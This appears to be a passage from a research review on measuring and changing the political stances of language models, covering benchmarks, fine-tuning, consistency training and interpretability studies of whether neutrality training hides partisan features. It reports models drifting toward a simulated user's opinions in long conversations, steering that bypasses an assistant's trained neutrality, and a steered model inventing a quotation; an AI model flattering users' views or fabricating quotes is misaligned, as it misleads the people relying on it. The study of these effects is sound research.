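
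| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

A 30-word limit leaves a model little room for a second point of view. The other instructions had a more surprising effect, since none of them mentions politics. One told the model not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word "essay" led models to argue for one side. The evidence for this is weak because the differences were within the margin of error.

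The choice of questions matters because the Post counted some widely shared views as left-leaning. For example, it asked models whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would presumably say no too, but the Post counted answers that argued only against conquest as left-only. Only Gemini also offered an argument in favour, so its answer was counted as two-sided.

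Removing the fringe questions could also change Arya's result. The percentages in the rerun fit 19 questions asked five times each, which means that the author dropped 11 of the Post's 30. Arya gave left-only answers to 15 of the 30. If many of those 15 were among the dropped questions, Arya may have been giving answers that most conservatives would accept. Nobody appears to have rerun the test on Arya or Grok without the fringe questions, so Arya's result is one of the least secure in the Post's test, although it is the most striking.

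GPT-5.5 passed one neutrality test and failed another. On Anthropic's public test, it treated 90 per cent of paired requests even-handedly. In the Post's test, it gave only left-leaning arguments 80 per cent of the time, and when forced to choose between policies, it took positions close to Biden's.

These results are compatible. When a user asks for paired essays on higher taxes for the wealthy, GPT-5.5 can write both equally well whatever its own stance. When a user asks whether those taxes should rise and allows only 30 words, GPT-5.5 has to select an argument, and it selects the one for higher taxes. It also picks that side when it must choose a policy. GPT-5.5 could have the same left-leaning stance on taxes in all three cases, and only Anthropic's test would not detect it.

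The same set of answers can pass or fail depending on how the tester scores it. In the rerun without the system prompt and fringe questions, GPT-5.5 included arguments from both sides in 77 of its 95 answers, which looks like a pass. But two newer models rated the overall leaning of 64 of the 95 as at least somewhat left of centre, although most were moderate. At least 46 answers (77 + 64 − 95) therefore presented both sides while leaning left. Claude did better on both scores, always giving both sides and showing no partisan preference in 81 per cent of its answers.

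System prompts can also improve one score at the expense of another. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, Claude became more balanced partly by doing less of what users asked. Its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent, leaving the average almost unchanged.

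A system prompt may also explain why Grok's scores differ so much between tests. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent when Anthropic tested it, while Grok 4.3 scored 53 per cent when Phan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's public prompts. The two versions score almost the same on the Center for AI Safety's own measures, which suggests the newer one is not simply worse. Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored within about six points of their earlier results, so a stricter grader is also unlikely to be the main cause. Anthropic had tested Grok with a system prompt, and Phan and colleagues appear to have used the programming interface without one. If that explains the gap, much of Grok's even-handedness came from its instructions rather than its training.

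Questionnaires have weaknesses too. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 300 configurations each, varying the language, wording, answer format and order of options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the configuration. Asking a model to write out its answer before choosing an option also changed the result.

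Debevc and colleagues worked out the test's hidden scoring from 372 sets of random answers. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, which runs from −10 to +10, and switching between the extreme answers on one of them shifts it by 1.11 points on average. A few inconsistent answers can therefore change a model's score noticeably. Random answers average out at the exact centre, so a model that answers at random can look moderate. If the options always appear in the usual order, a model that picks the first one whatever the statement scores 4.36 points towards authoritarian.

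Arya's position is therefore less certain than its label implies, though random answers alone would have put it near the centre, not on the far right. Brookings' two quizzes may give different results for Grok because they cover different topics, or because a few of its economic answers happened to lean the same way.

Most of these tests also end after one answer, but a model could easily balance its first answer and still shift towards the user's view by its tenth. The company Vetto ran conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which a simulated user with political views pressed the model. Grok 4.3 met Vetto's standard for neutrality most often, in 72 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 30 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest. When models failed, they had usually drifted towards the user's opinion. Vetto designed the benchmark itself, and other groups have not repeated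 it.

### Resistance or weak effort

The argument from ease of change needs its second premise, that targeted training easily shifts models' political stances. Google's results do little to support that premise. Gemini gave both sides more often than any other model in the Post's test, which shows that a developer can get balanced answers to single questions. But Gemini repeatedly refused to answer Brookings' quizzes, and Phan and colleagues left it out of their forced-choice comparison because it almost always declined to pick between policies it rated about equally. Those refusals would look the same whether Gemini had strong political stances or none.

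xAI and Gab are more informative because their models do take sides. One reading of their results is that political stances resist training. Two companies with strong motives tried to move their models away from the left, and a year or more later both models still gave more left-only than right-only answers to the Post. On that reading, the premise is false, or at least true only of individual answers.

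The details fit weak or badly aimed effort better. Musk's complaint about one answer led to a different answer the next day, and more than half of the answers in the New York Times' comparison moved right within about two months. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public views, but leaned left on many other topics. We would expect this pattern if xAI changed the answers it noticed and left the rest alone. xAI also says it wants a truth-seeking model, so it may not regard every left-leaning answer as a mistake.

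Gab's training clearly changed Arya's answers to multiple-choice questions. If Gab mostly trained the model to pick conservative options or repeat conservative positions, it may never have taught the model to build a conservative argument in its own words. The garbled options and changing answers suggest the training was rather crude, and better training might have carried over to open questions.

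Another possibility, less favorable to the premise, is that xAI did try to move Grok's politics as a whole but shifted it only on some topics, because a change on one topic did not spread to others. A model trained on the same web text as its rivals, or on their outputs, as The Decoder suggests Grok was, would keep giving left-leaning answers wherever xAI had not trained it otherwise. Individual stances would then be easy to change, but the overall lean would be hard to change because it consists of so many stances.

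The independent tests can't show whether the models' political lean is hard to shift or the companies made too little effort, because neither company has disclosed how much political training it did, on which topics, or what it tried and abandoned. xAI changed single answers overnight, which supports the premise that such answers are easy to shift. No commercial model is yet a clear example of an easy shift in a model's whole lean, in open answers as well as forced choices, but the failures so far are poor evidence that such a shift would be difficult.

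## How much training it takes to move a political stance

Unlike xAI and Gab, academic researchers usually publish how many training examples they used, what the examples contained and how far the model's political stance moved. Their methods range from adding a sentence to the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, to reinforcement learning on a thousand requests.

### Changing the prompt

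Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, tested how far prompts alone can shift models' answers to 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. They compared each model's answers under a left-wing prompt with its answers under a right-wing one.

Bianchi and colleagues used system prompts to tell models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing political consultant, then tried adding positions on nine issues, including abortion and gun control, to the prompts. Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few of their answers. The main exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model.

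Examples in the user's message worked better. Putting four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers before the test question shifted the models substantially, mainly on economic questions. The shift grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

But much of that shift may not have been political. Bianchi and colleagues reversed the wording of the test questions, so that "yes" became the answer against freedom. A model that had learned a political position from the examples should have switched from yes to no. Most models instead shifted the wrong way, as if the left-wing examples had made them more right-wing. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on similar questionnaires. A simpler possibility is that the examples changed how often the models answered yes, whatever the question.

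A final test mixed both wordings and used nine examples. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano still shifted clearly on both kinds of freedom in all six languages tested. Most of the other models shifted little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted at all in English. A few examples can therefore change the political answers of some recent models, but the evidence for older and smaller models is much weaker than it first looked.

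Asking a model to play a character has a larger effect. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. They then repeated the test with every character labelled "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian". The table gives the average shift on each axis, which runs from −10 to +10. Positive shifts are towards the right on the economic axis and towards authoritarian on the social axis.

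| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
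| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, and moved the three largest models roughly three to six times as far as the left-libertarian label did. GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern in a small check. These shifts are well above the test's noise. Rewording the instructions moved Llama 3.1 70B by an average of 0.40 points on the economic axis, while the right-authoritarian label moved it 4.67 points.

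This asymmetry probably tells us little beyond the fact that all seven models gave mostly left-libertarian answers before the labels were added. If the models had a leftward pull that resisted prompting, moving them right should have been harder than moving them left, but it was easier. That doesn't show a rightward pull either, because a label specifies a position, so the size of the shift depends on where the model starts. Suppose a model starts at −4 and would place a left-libertarian character at −5 and a right-authoritarian one at +1. It would move one point left or five points right, even if it adopted both characters equally readily.

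Three of the small models moved right on economics when Bernardelle and colleagues labelled their characters left-libertarian. In American usage, "libertarian" suggests free markets, and the smaller models may have given that word more weight than "left". Qwen2.5 7B even moved further right under this label than under the right-authoritarian one. All the models with 70 billion parameters or more moved left as intended, presumably because they are better at combining the two words.

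Larger models also gave a wider range of answers when the characters had no added label. Across the 200,000 characters, Llama 3.1 70B's answers covered 49 per cent of the political grid, compared with 35 per cent for the 8B version. The models tended to answer further to the right as businesspeople and further to the left as historians. The more capable models in this group were, if anything, more flexible, but this is weak evidence about how firmly a model holds its default stances, because playing a conservative only requires knowing what conservatives tend to say.

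Researchers can also shift a model's political answers without retraining it. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes changing the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that carry information between words, while the model runs. This moved answers towards a chosen ideology in several languages. The effect lasts only as long as the intervention, so a lasting change still requires training.

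### Fine-tuning on one side's answers

In an early demonstration, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) trained three versions of GPT-3.5, named LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT. He trained RightWingGPT on 31,848 short texts, about 6.8 million tokens, and it then scored on the right in all four political tests he used. He trained DepolarizingGPT on 14,293 longer texts, about 17.1 million tokens, and it moved closer to the centre on average. Rozado called this a low volume of data. It is low compared with pretraining, but later experiments used far less.

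In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, using only two to three dozen pairs of instructions and answers per model. They then asked each version for open-ended responses to 105 statements on subjects such as taxes, abortion, guns and religion. With so few training pairs, most of the statements must have been new to the models. Another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement, plus a category for declining to take a position.

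The largest change was in how often the models declined to take a position. The original GPT-3.5 declined in 92.55 per cent of its responses, compared with 0.42 per cent for the liberal version and 1.66 per cent for the conservative one. For Llama, the rate fell from 55 per cent to about 4 and 13 per cent respectively. The trained versions also separated politically, with each original model scoring between its liberal and conservative versions.

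In Wachter and colleagues' study, a few dozen training examples removed almost all of GPT-3.5's reluctance to take sides, whichever side the examples took. The study also concludes that unmodified models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed, because they mostly avoid taking sides. That conclusion is less clear, since a model that avoids taking sides may still have a stance, and GPT-3.5's original political score rests on only the 7 per cent or so of responses in which it took a position.

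Graham and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers to move it left or right, also compared training with prompting directly. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt moved its answers in the same direction as training on all 200, but much less. Part of the difference may be due to the number of examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Similarly, *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that telling an already fine-tuned model which ideology to express improved the results only marginally.

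The shift in GPT-4.1 was largest on political subjects, but it also reached everyday ones such as holiday planning and food. Answers barely changed on control questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. A separate multiple-choice test, which needed no judge model, showed the same pattern. The model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

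The training didn't even have to be about politics. Graham and colleagues trained models on 100 questions about music, answered in the voice of either a working-class country fan or a progressive listener to pop, indie and hip-hop. These models also shifted across unrelated political topics. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned which tastes and opinions tend to go together in people, and to have inferred from the examples what kind of person was speaking.

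Training on right-wing economics seems to have made the model less restrained as well as changing which side it favoured, as in Wachter and colleagues' experiment. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views and 85 for hard-left views, and had a judge score the extremity of the answers from 0 to 1. After the training, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left prompts. A move to the right can't explain the increase on the hard-left prompts.

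Graham and colleagues also wrote a balanced version of the 200 economics answers, and training GPT-4.1 on it moved the model to the right of where it started. If the model began on the left, balanced text would lie to its right, which may explain the shift. A developer who trains a model on balanced answers, intending only to change how it discusses politics, could also shift its stances.

### How a change on one topic spreads to others

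Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied this spread in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They trained models on one topic at a time, using roughly 1,000 examples per topic, and tested them on all six.

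Training a model on right-leaning answers about race also moved its answers on the economy to the right. Zhang and colleagues scored stances from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For Llama 3.1 8B, their summary measure of movement on the untrained topics was 0.52 after training on race and 0.85 after training on crime, which are large shifts on a scale two points wide.

They then looked for the cause among the model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. About 4 per cent of neurons behaved differently in left-trained and right-trained models whatever the training topic, while fewer than 1 per cent did so for only one topic. When they froze the first group during training, the average movement on untrained topics in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.63 to 0.42. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce it. Two-thirds of the movement remained, so these neurons explain only part of it.

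In these experiments, the effects of training on one topic spread to others, and in GPT-4.1 they spread from economics to food. This makes it less likely that Grok's results are mixed because its political lean is too scattered for changes on some topics to spread to the rest. It is more likely that xAI relied heavily on system prompts, trained on very specific answers, or followed its political training with other training that partly reversed the effect. The experiments can't show which of these happened, because each model in them was trained for a single purpose, whereas a company combines many kinds of training.

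### Training for consistency

The interventions described so far were meant to make models partisan. Phan and colleagues, whose tests found that every leading model treated left and right unevenly, tried to train this unevenness away. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. Half the prompts trained helpfulness and half trained balance, each with its own reward.

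The helpfulness prompts are requests for one side of a question, in the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, position or public figure from the left or the right. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores each answer from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a direct and thoughtful response. The reward rises with the score, from −4 to 2.

The balance prompts are open-ended, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each one, Gemini had already written two reference answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing reference) to 5 (like the right-wing one). The reward is

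r = b × h,

where b is 4 for an answer at the midpoint, 2 for one step to either side and 1 at the extremes, and h is 0 for a useless answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for real substance.

A model rewarded only for balance could hedge everything and say nothing of substance, and one rewarded only for helpfulness could write whatever each user asked for and still give one side kinder wording. Multiplying the balance score b by the helpfulness score h discourages hedging. A balanced, substantive answer scores 4 × 3 = 12, while a balanced but evasive one scores 4 × 1 = 4. Even a slightly slanted answer with substance scores higher than the evasive one, at 2 × 3 = 6.

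The training worked well on its own terms, and it also changed the model in ways that the rewards did not directly target.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's public test | 82% | 98% |
| Typical gap in the value of lives, by race | 38-fold | 3.3-fold |
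| Typical gap in the value of lives, by political orientation | 28-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Typical gap in the value of lives, by religion | 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Position on the left–right policy axis | −8.1 | −5.0 |

Phan and colleagues scored the two consistency measures with GPT-5.5 rather than Gemini, the training judge, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to write answers that Gemini scores highly. The size of the gain depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, sentiment consistency after training was 45.2 per cent, which was still higher than any leading model's score from the same judge.

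The figures for lives come from forced choices between outcomes that affect different numbers of people from different groups. If a model treats saving ten people from one group as equal to saving one person from another, the gap is tenfold. Phan and colleagues averaged the gaps on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts the results back into ordinary multiples. Before training, Qwen's choices put the lives of white people well above those of every other racial group. After training, the gaps were much smaller, but the typical gap was still more than threefold.

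None of the training prompts asked Qwen to trade some lives for others, so its new habits carried over to a very different task. Slocum and colleagues used this kind of generality as a sign of depth. But this is stronger evidence of transfer to new tasks than of transfer to new topics. Phan and colleagues drew about 500 training topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which covers politics and religion, so Qwen had probably practised writing even-handedly about some of the same groups.

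The policy axis is based on choices between 136 proposals for US policy, and zero is about midway between the simulated Joe Biden and Mitt Romney. Qwen moved 3.1 points towards zero, a little under two-fifths of the distance, but was still clearly left of centre, with the same score as Claude Opus 4.7.

When a model is rewarded for balanced writing, what it chooses can therefore change as well as how it presents the choices. Yet Qwen scored 98 per cent for even-handedness while keeping more than half of its original lean. A single score also can't show whether Qwen changed sides on some policies or became less decided about many of them.

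Mazeika and colleagues had earlier tried to change a model's choices directly by retraining Llama 3.1 8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people who deliberate on policy and make recommendations. In the simulation, language models played the members. The researchers report that the retraining reduced the model's political bias and that the effect carried over to situations outside the training data.

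The two methods train models towards different targets. Phan and colleagues reward the midpoint between left and right, which they acknowledge is not necessarily the consensus on an issue. If 85 per cent of citizens favour background checks for gun buyers, a model trained towards an assembly's views should favour them too, while one trained towards the midpoint should present the two sides evenly.

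An assembly may therefore represent the public better, but if the language models that simulate its members lean left, the assembly may too, and training towards it would preserve part of the lean it was meant to remove. The midpoint method has a similar problem, since it depends on Gemini writing equally slanted reference answers for both sides. Phan and colleagues found that almost all of Gemini's pairs were clearly distinguishable, but this does not show that the two slants were equally strong.

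### When any training moves the score

All of these results depend on tests whose scores may change with training for reasons unrelated to politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. For each task they used one dataset full of political text and one that was politically neutral. They then ran the Political Compass Test 2,693 times, varying the prompt and other settings.

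Neutral training data moved the scores about as often as political data did. In 16 comparisons for each kind of data (four models and four tasks), neutral data produced a statistically significant shift on the social axis in 15, and political data in 13. On the economic axis, each did so in 11. Kamal and colleagues found the same thing with a second questionnaire. They point out that people don't change their political answers after reading mathematical formulae, and they doubt that such tests measure language models' political views at all.

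Kamal and colleagues trained three copies of each model on the same scientific summaries with different random seeds, and the copies scored about the same, so the shifts were not random noise. One explanation is that the training changed how the models answer questionnaires. Debevc and colleagues found that a tendency to pick the first option changes a model's score whatever its politics, and becoming more agreeable may do the same.

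Another possible explanation is that neutral data does change stances. Bhatia and colleagues saw models' answers on immigration shift after training on ordinary instruction data, and Graham and colleagues cite work by Terry (2026) in which training on preferences between sports teams shifted political answers. If so, stances would be even easier to move than the targeted experiments suggest. Kamal and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

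The problem is less serious for experiments that train the same model in both directions. Suppose that any training moves a model's score one point to the right, and that political content moves it two more points towards the side it favours. The right-trained version will shift by +3 and the left-trained version by −1. Either shift alone would misstate the effect of the content, but the four-point gap between them is due entirely to the content. Rozado, Wachter and colleagues, and Graham and colleagues all trained versions in opposite directions, and the versions moved apart. Kamal and colleagues' political datasets were not designed to push models towards one side, so their study does not rule out a separate effect from one-sided data.

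The results for consistency training and the citizens' assembly are less secure, because each had only one target. Training on 1,000 prompts about an apolitical subject, such as cooking, might have produced some of Qwen's 3.1-point move towards the centre. General drift is a less natural explanation for the change in the values Qwen placed on lives, which became more equal across race, religion, political orientation and public figures. But training that made Qwen less decided about everything could also have this effect. Phan and colleagues could test this by running the same reinforcement learning on apolitical prompts and repeating the forced choices.

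### What small models leave unknown

Most of the models that researchers have retrained in these experiments are small, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The exceptions are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, the latter from April 2025. Researchers use small models because they can train them cheaply and inspect their internals. But if a stance changes easily in a model with 3 billion parameters, that is weak evidence against the existence of a value that might appear only in very capable models.

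It is unclear whether leading models would be harder to move. They have had much more post-training, which might make their behaviour more stable. But they also need fewer examples to recognise a pattern, and the largest models moved furthest in Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment. Graham and colleagues found the same kind of shift in GPT-4.1 as in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, so there is no sign so far that stronger models are harder to move, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

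A leading developer could test at little cost whether more capable models are harder to move. It could train its current model and several earlier ones on the same 200 left-wing and 200 right-wing answers, then compare how far each moved in either direction. If resistance to moving right grew with capability while resistance to moving left did not, it would be hard to attribute the difference to longer post-training making models harder to change in general. If every generation moved about as easily as GPT-4.1, the finding that targeted training shifts political stances would depend less on small and outdated models.

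## Whether neutrality training changes the model or only its answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write, which can't show whether a balanced model has no political preference or has one that its answers don't express. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also look at what happens inside the model as it processes a political question.

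In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024 as both a base model and an assistant. Tam concludes that post-training taught the assistant to write neutrally but left intact what the model had learned about the two American parties. The measurements support this conclusion, but they don't show that the assistant is hiding a political stance of its own.

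### Finding party in the model's internal states

As Llama processes text, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers called a hidden state. Slocum and colleagues used probes on such numbers to detect whether a model treats a claim as true. Tam detected political party with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

Tam trained probes on 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress, using each author's party as the correct answer. The main results come from layer 18 of the assistant. The probe's weights, ω, define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the party score of a hidden state h is

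s = h · ω,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding them up. Higher scores are more Republican. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican one higher about 93.5 per cent of the time.

Tam's companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), reports that the same assistant named the correct party for only 64.4 per cent of the tweets when asked directly. The gap between the two percentages suggests that the model contains more information about party than its answers show, although the percentages measure different things and many tweets, such as holiday greetings, give no clue to party.

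### What differed between the base model and the assistant

Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Some were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others were about history, science or everyday matters like cooking a steak.

| Party score across the 84 prompts | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
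| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The assistant's scores covered less than a quarter of the base model's range, and its writing was also more neutral. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's voice, while the assistant described it from the outside and listed its positions. On abortion, the base model generated an argument that access should be a right, whereas the assistant described the subject as complex and gave arguments on both sides.

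Tam used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out what made up these scores. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. Tam's autoencoder had 32,768 features and could use only 64 at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Tam identified five features with clear political content, including one for attacks on Joe Biden and one for progressive advocacy. The base model activated these features on a few of the 84 prompts, and the assistant activated them on none.

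Tam then added one feature at a time to each version's hidden states while it completed 12 of the prompts. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature added and a moral imperative with the progressive feature added. The assistant described the programmes neutrally both times, with only a slight change of emphasis.

Tam calls this neutrality functional, not structural. On this account, the assistant behaves neutrally because post-training disconnected its partisan features from its writing. The features remain, so bypassing the trained behaviour could bring partisan writing back.

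### How far the measurements support this

The narrower range of scores is the weakest part of the evidence. Tam trained the probe on the assistant, so the probe's direction may not separate the parties in the base model. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. The Heritage Foundation prompt scored 1.253 in the base model, about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet ((1.253 − 0.080) / 0.097), so its score probably reflects something other than party.

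The assistant's scores are hard to interpret too. Its average of 0.169 was further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, even though its answers were balanced. Tam traces about two-thirds of this average to a constant that comes from building the dictionary out of congressional tweets. Another fifth or so comes from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, which can make a model score as more Republican because that style was more common in Republican tweets.

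The narrowing may not be specific to politics either. Across the 84 prompts, the assistant used 244 different features and the base model used 706. If the assistant starts most of its answers in the same explanatory style, its hidden states will be more alike in every respect, including party. Tam could test this by measuring whether scores also narrowed along directions unrelated to politics.

The five political features were inactive in the assistant, but this is less striking because they were rarely active in the base model either. There, the anti-Biden feature activated on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and the social justice advocacy feature activated on six prompts, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The five features can still activate in the assistant, since Tam identified them from its hidden states as it read partisan tweets. The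 84 prompts may not have been the kind of text that activates them.

The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. The same change made the base model partisan and left the assistant neutral. But it doesn't show that post-training cut the connection completely. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam pushed the assistant along the whole party direction, and it took sides. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. At the strongest setting in *The Neutral Mask*, adding the full direction changes the party score about eight times as much as adding the anti-Biden feature (12.00 against 1.46), so the assistant may only have needed a bigger push to take sides.

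*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, the 2025 study that shifted models' answers by adjusting attention heads, supports this reading. It identified the attention heads in the same assistant that responded most differently to liberal and conservative English texts. Adjusting them moved the assistant's Political Compass answers in the chosen direction in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, although unusable answers became much more common in some of these languages. The test was multiple choice with four options, so the assistant had less opportunity to give a balanced overview, which may be part of why this steering worked when steering with Tam's single features did not.

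All of this evidence comes from one small model. Meta trained the assistant with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation but not with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic uses to teach Claude even-handedness. Meta's post-training also taught the model to follow instructions and write like an assistant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neutrality training.

### Why knowing how parties talk is not a political view

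A language model must represent how Republicans and Democrats talk in order to predict the next word of a political speech well or summarise a debate accurately. We should therefore expect to find a party direction in any competent model, whether its stances lean left, lean right or follow no consistent pattern. Finding that direction intact after neutrality training doesn't show that a stance has survived.

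The base model's completions look more like the work of many people than like evidence of the single hidden stance that Tam's image of a mask implies. The model wrote that abortion access should be a right, that Medicare for All would be a disaster and that Donald Trump's presidency had been a disaster for the environment. A base model continues a text as its likely author would, and different opening words suggest different authors.

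Some of the steering results also suggest that the party direction represents who is speaking as much as which policy they support. When Tam pushed the assistant left on repealing Obamacare, it quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid calling repeal reckless. When pushed right, it cited medical associations that also opposed repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the assistant quoted Barack Obama opposing the idea when pushed left, though the quotation appears to be invented, and defended the idea's legality when pushed right.

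Tam also tried removing the party direction, but this did not remove everything that makes the assistant favour a policy, and some answers were still partisan. The assistant wrote that Medicare for All would be a step back for patient care, which is a conservative framing, and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, which is a liberal one. Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread across its weights, that describing partisanship may take more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild what the intervention removed.

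A base model can still have a stance in the sense of a tendency across many answers, which one completion about Medicare can't reveal. To measure such tendencies, Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and collected 2,160 answers to each, 30 for each of 72 combinations of wording and instructions.

Researchers could test neutrality training better by taking this measurement before and after the training, with both open questions and forced choices. They could also train a probe to predict which option a model will choose, instead of which party wrote a text. If the probe still predicted the old choices after neutrality training had made the open answers neutral, that would be good evidence that the model still had a political stance.

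Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may instead be an artefact of forced-choice questions. In this account, when a model can't present both sides, its default choices happen to match positions that the tests count as progressive. But the format alone doesn't explain why so many models choose the left-leaning option, since random answers to the Political Compass Test average out at the centre. The simpler explanation is that the assistant can follow its neutrality norm on open questions but not on forced choices.

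### Which stage of training sets a stance

Neutrality training comes late in a model's development, so its effect depends partly on what earlier stages have already fixed. Bhatia and colleagues showed that the same base models took different stances depending on which of two ordinary instruction datasets they were trained on. They also tracked when the stances changed, by saving copies of the models throughout post-training and asking each copy 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic.

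Supervised fine-tuning changed stances early. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. The model was reproducing the style of its examples, since about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral.

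Preference optimisation with standard datasets usually had much less effect. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets tend to differ in tone or length but seldom in stance, so a model learns little about which side to take. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, which is a little strong because two of the three methods they tested raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points.

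Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised support on immigration by 53 points when the answers in each pair took opposite sides and the supportive one was preferred. Another method, PPO, barely changed the model, probably because it penalises moving away from the original model. Later training can therefore change stances, but only if the examples differ politically and the method lets the model change enough.

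Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reported a similar pattern in Gemini, where most safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim this holds for other models, and it may not hold for Claude, whose training directly rewards even-handed traits.

Bhatia and colleagues compared only stages of post-training, so their results are compatible with Ceron and colleagues' finding that most base models already had political stances. The Llama model learned quickly from WildChat, but it may have learned a habit of answering neutrally rather than a new view of immigration.

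The training method also affects whether an existing lean can be removed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used 200 survey questions on which the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans differ. They trained 11 copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. Among the copies' answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0 to 99 per cent across the copies.

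Liu and colleagues then tried to bring the copies back to an even split. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on mixtures at or near half and half did this for all 11. DPO on a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and those with extreme leans needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. When the training included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture worked for some of the copies.

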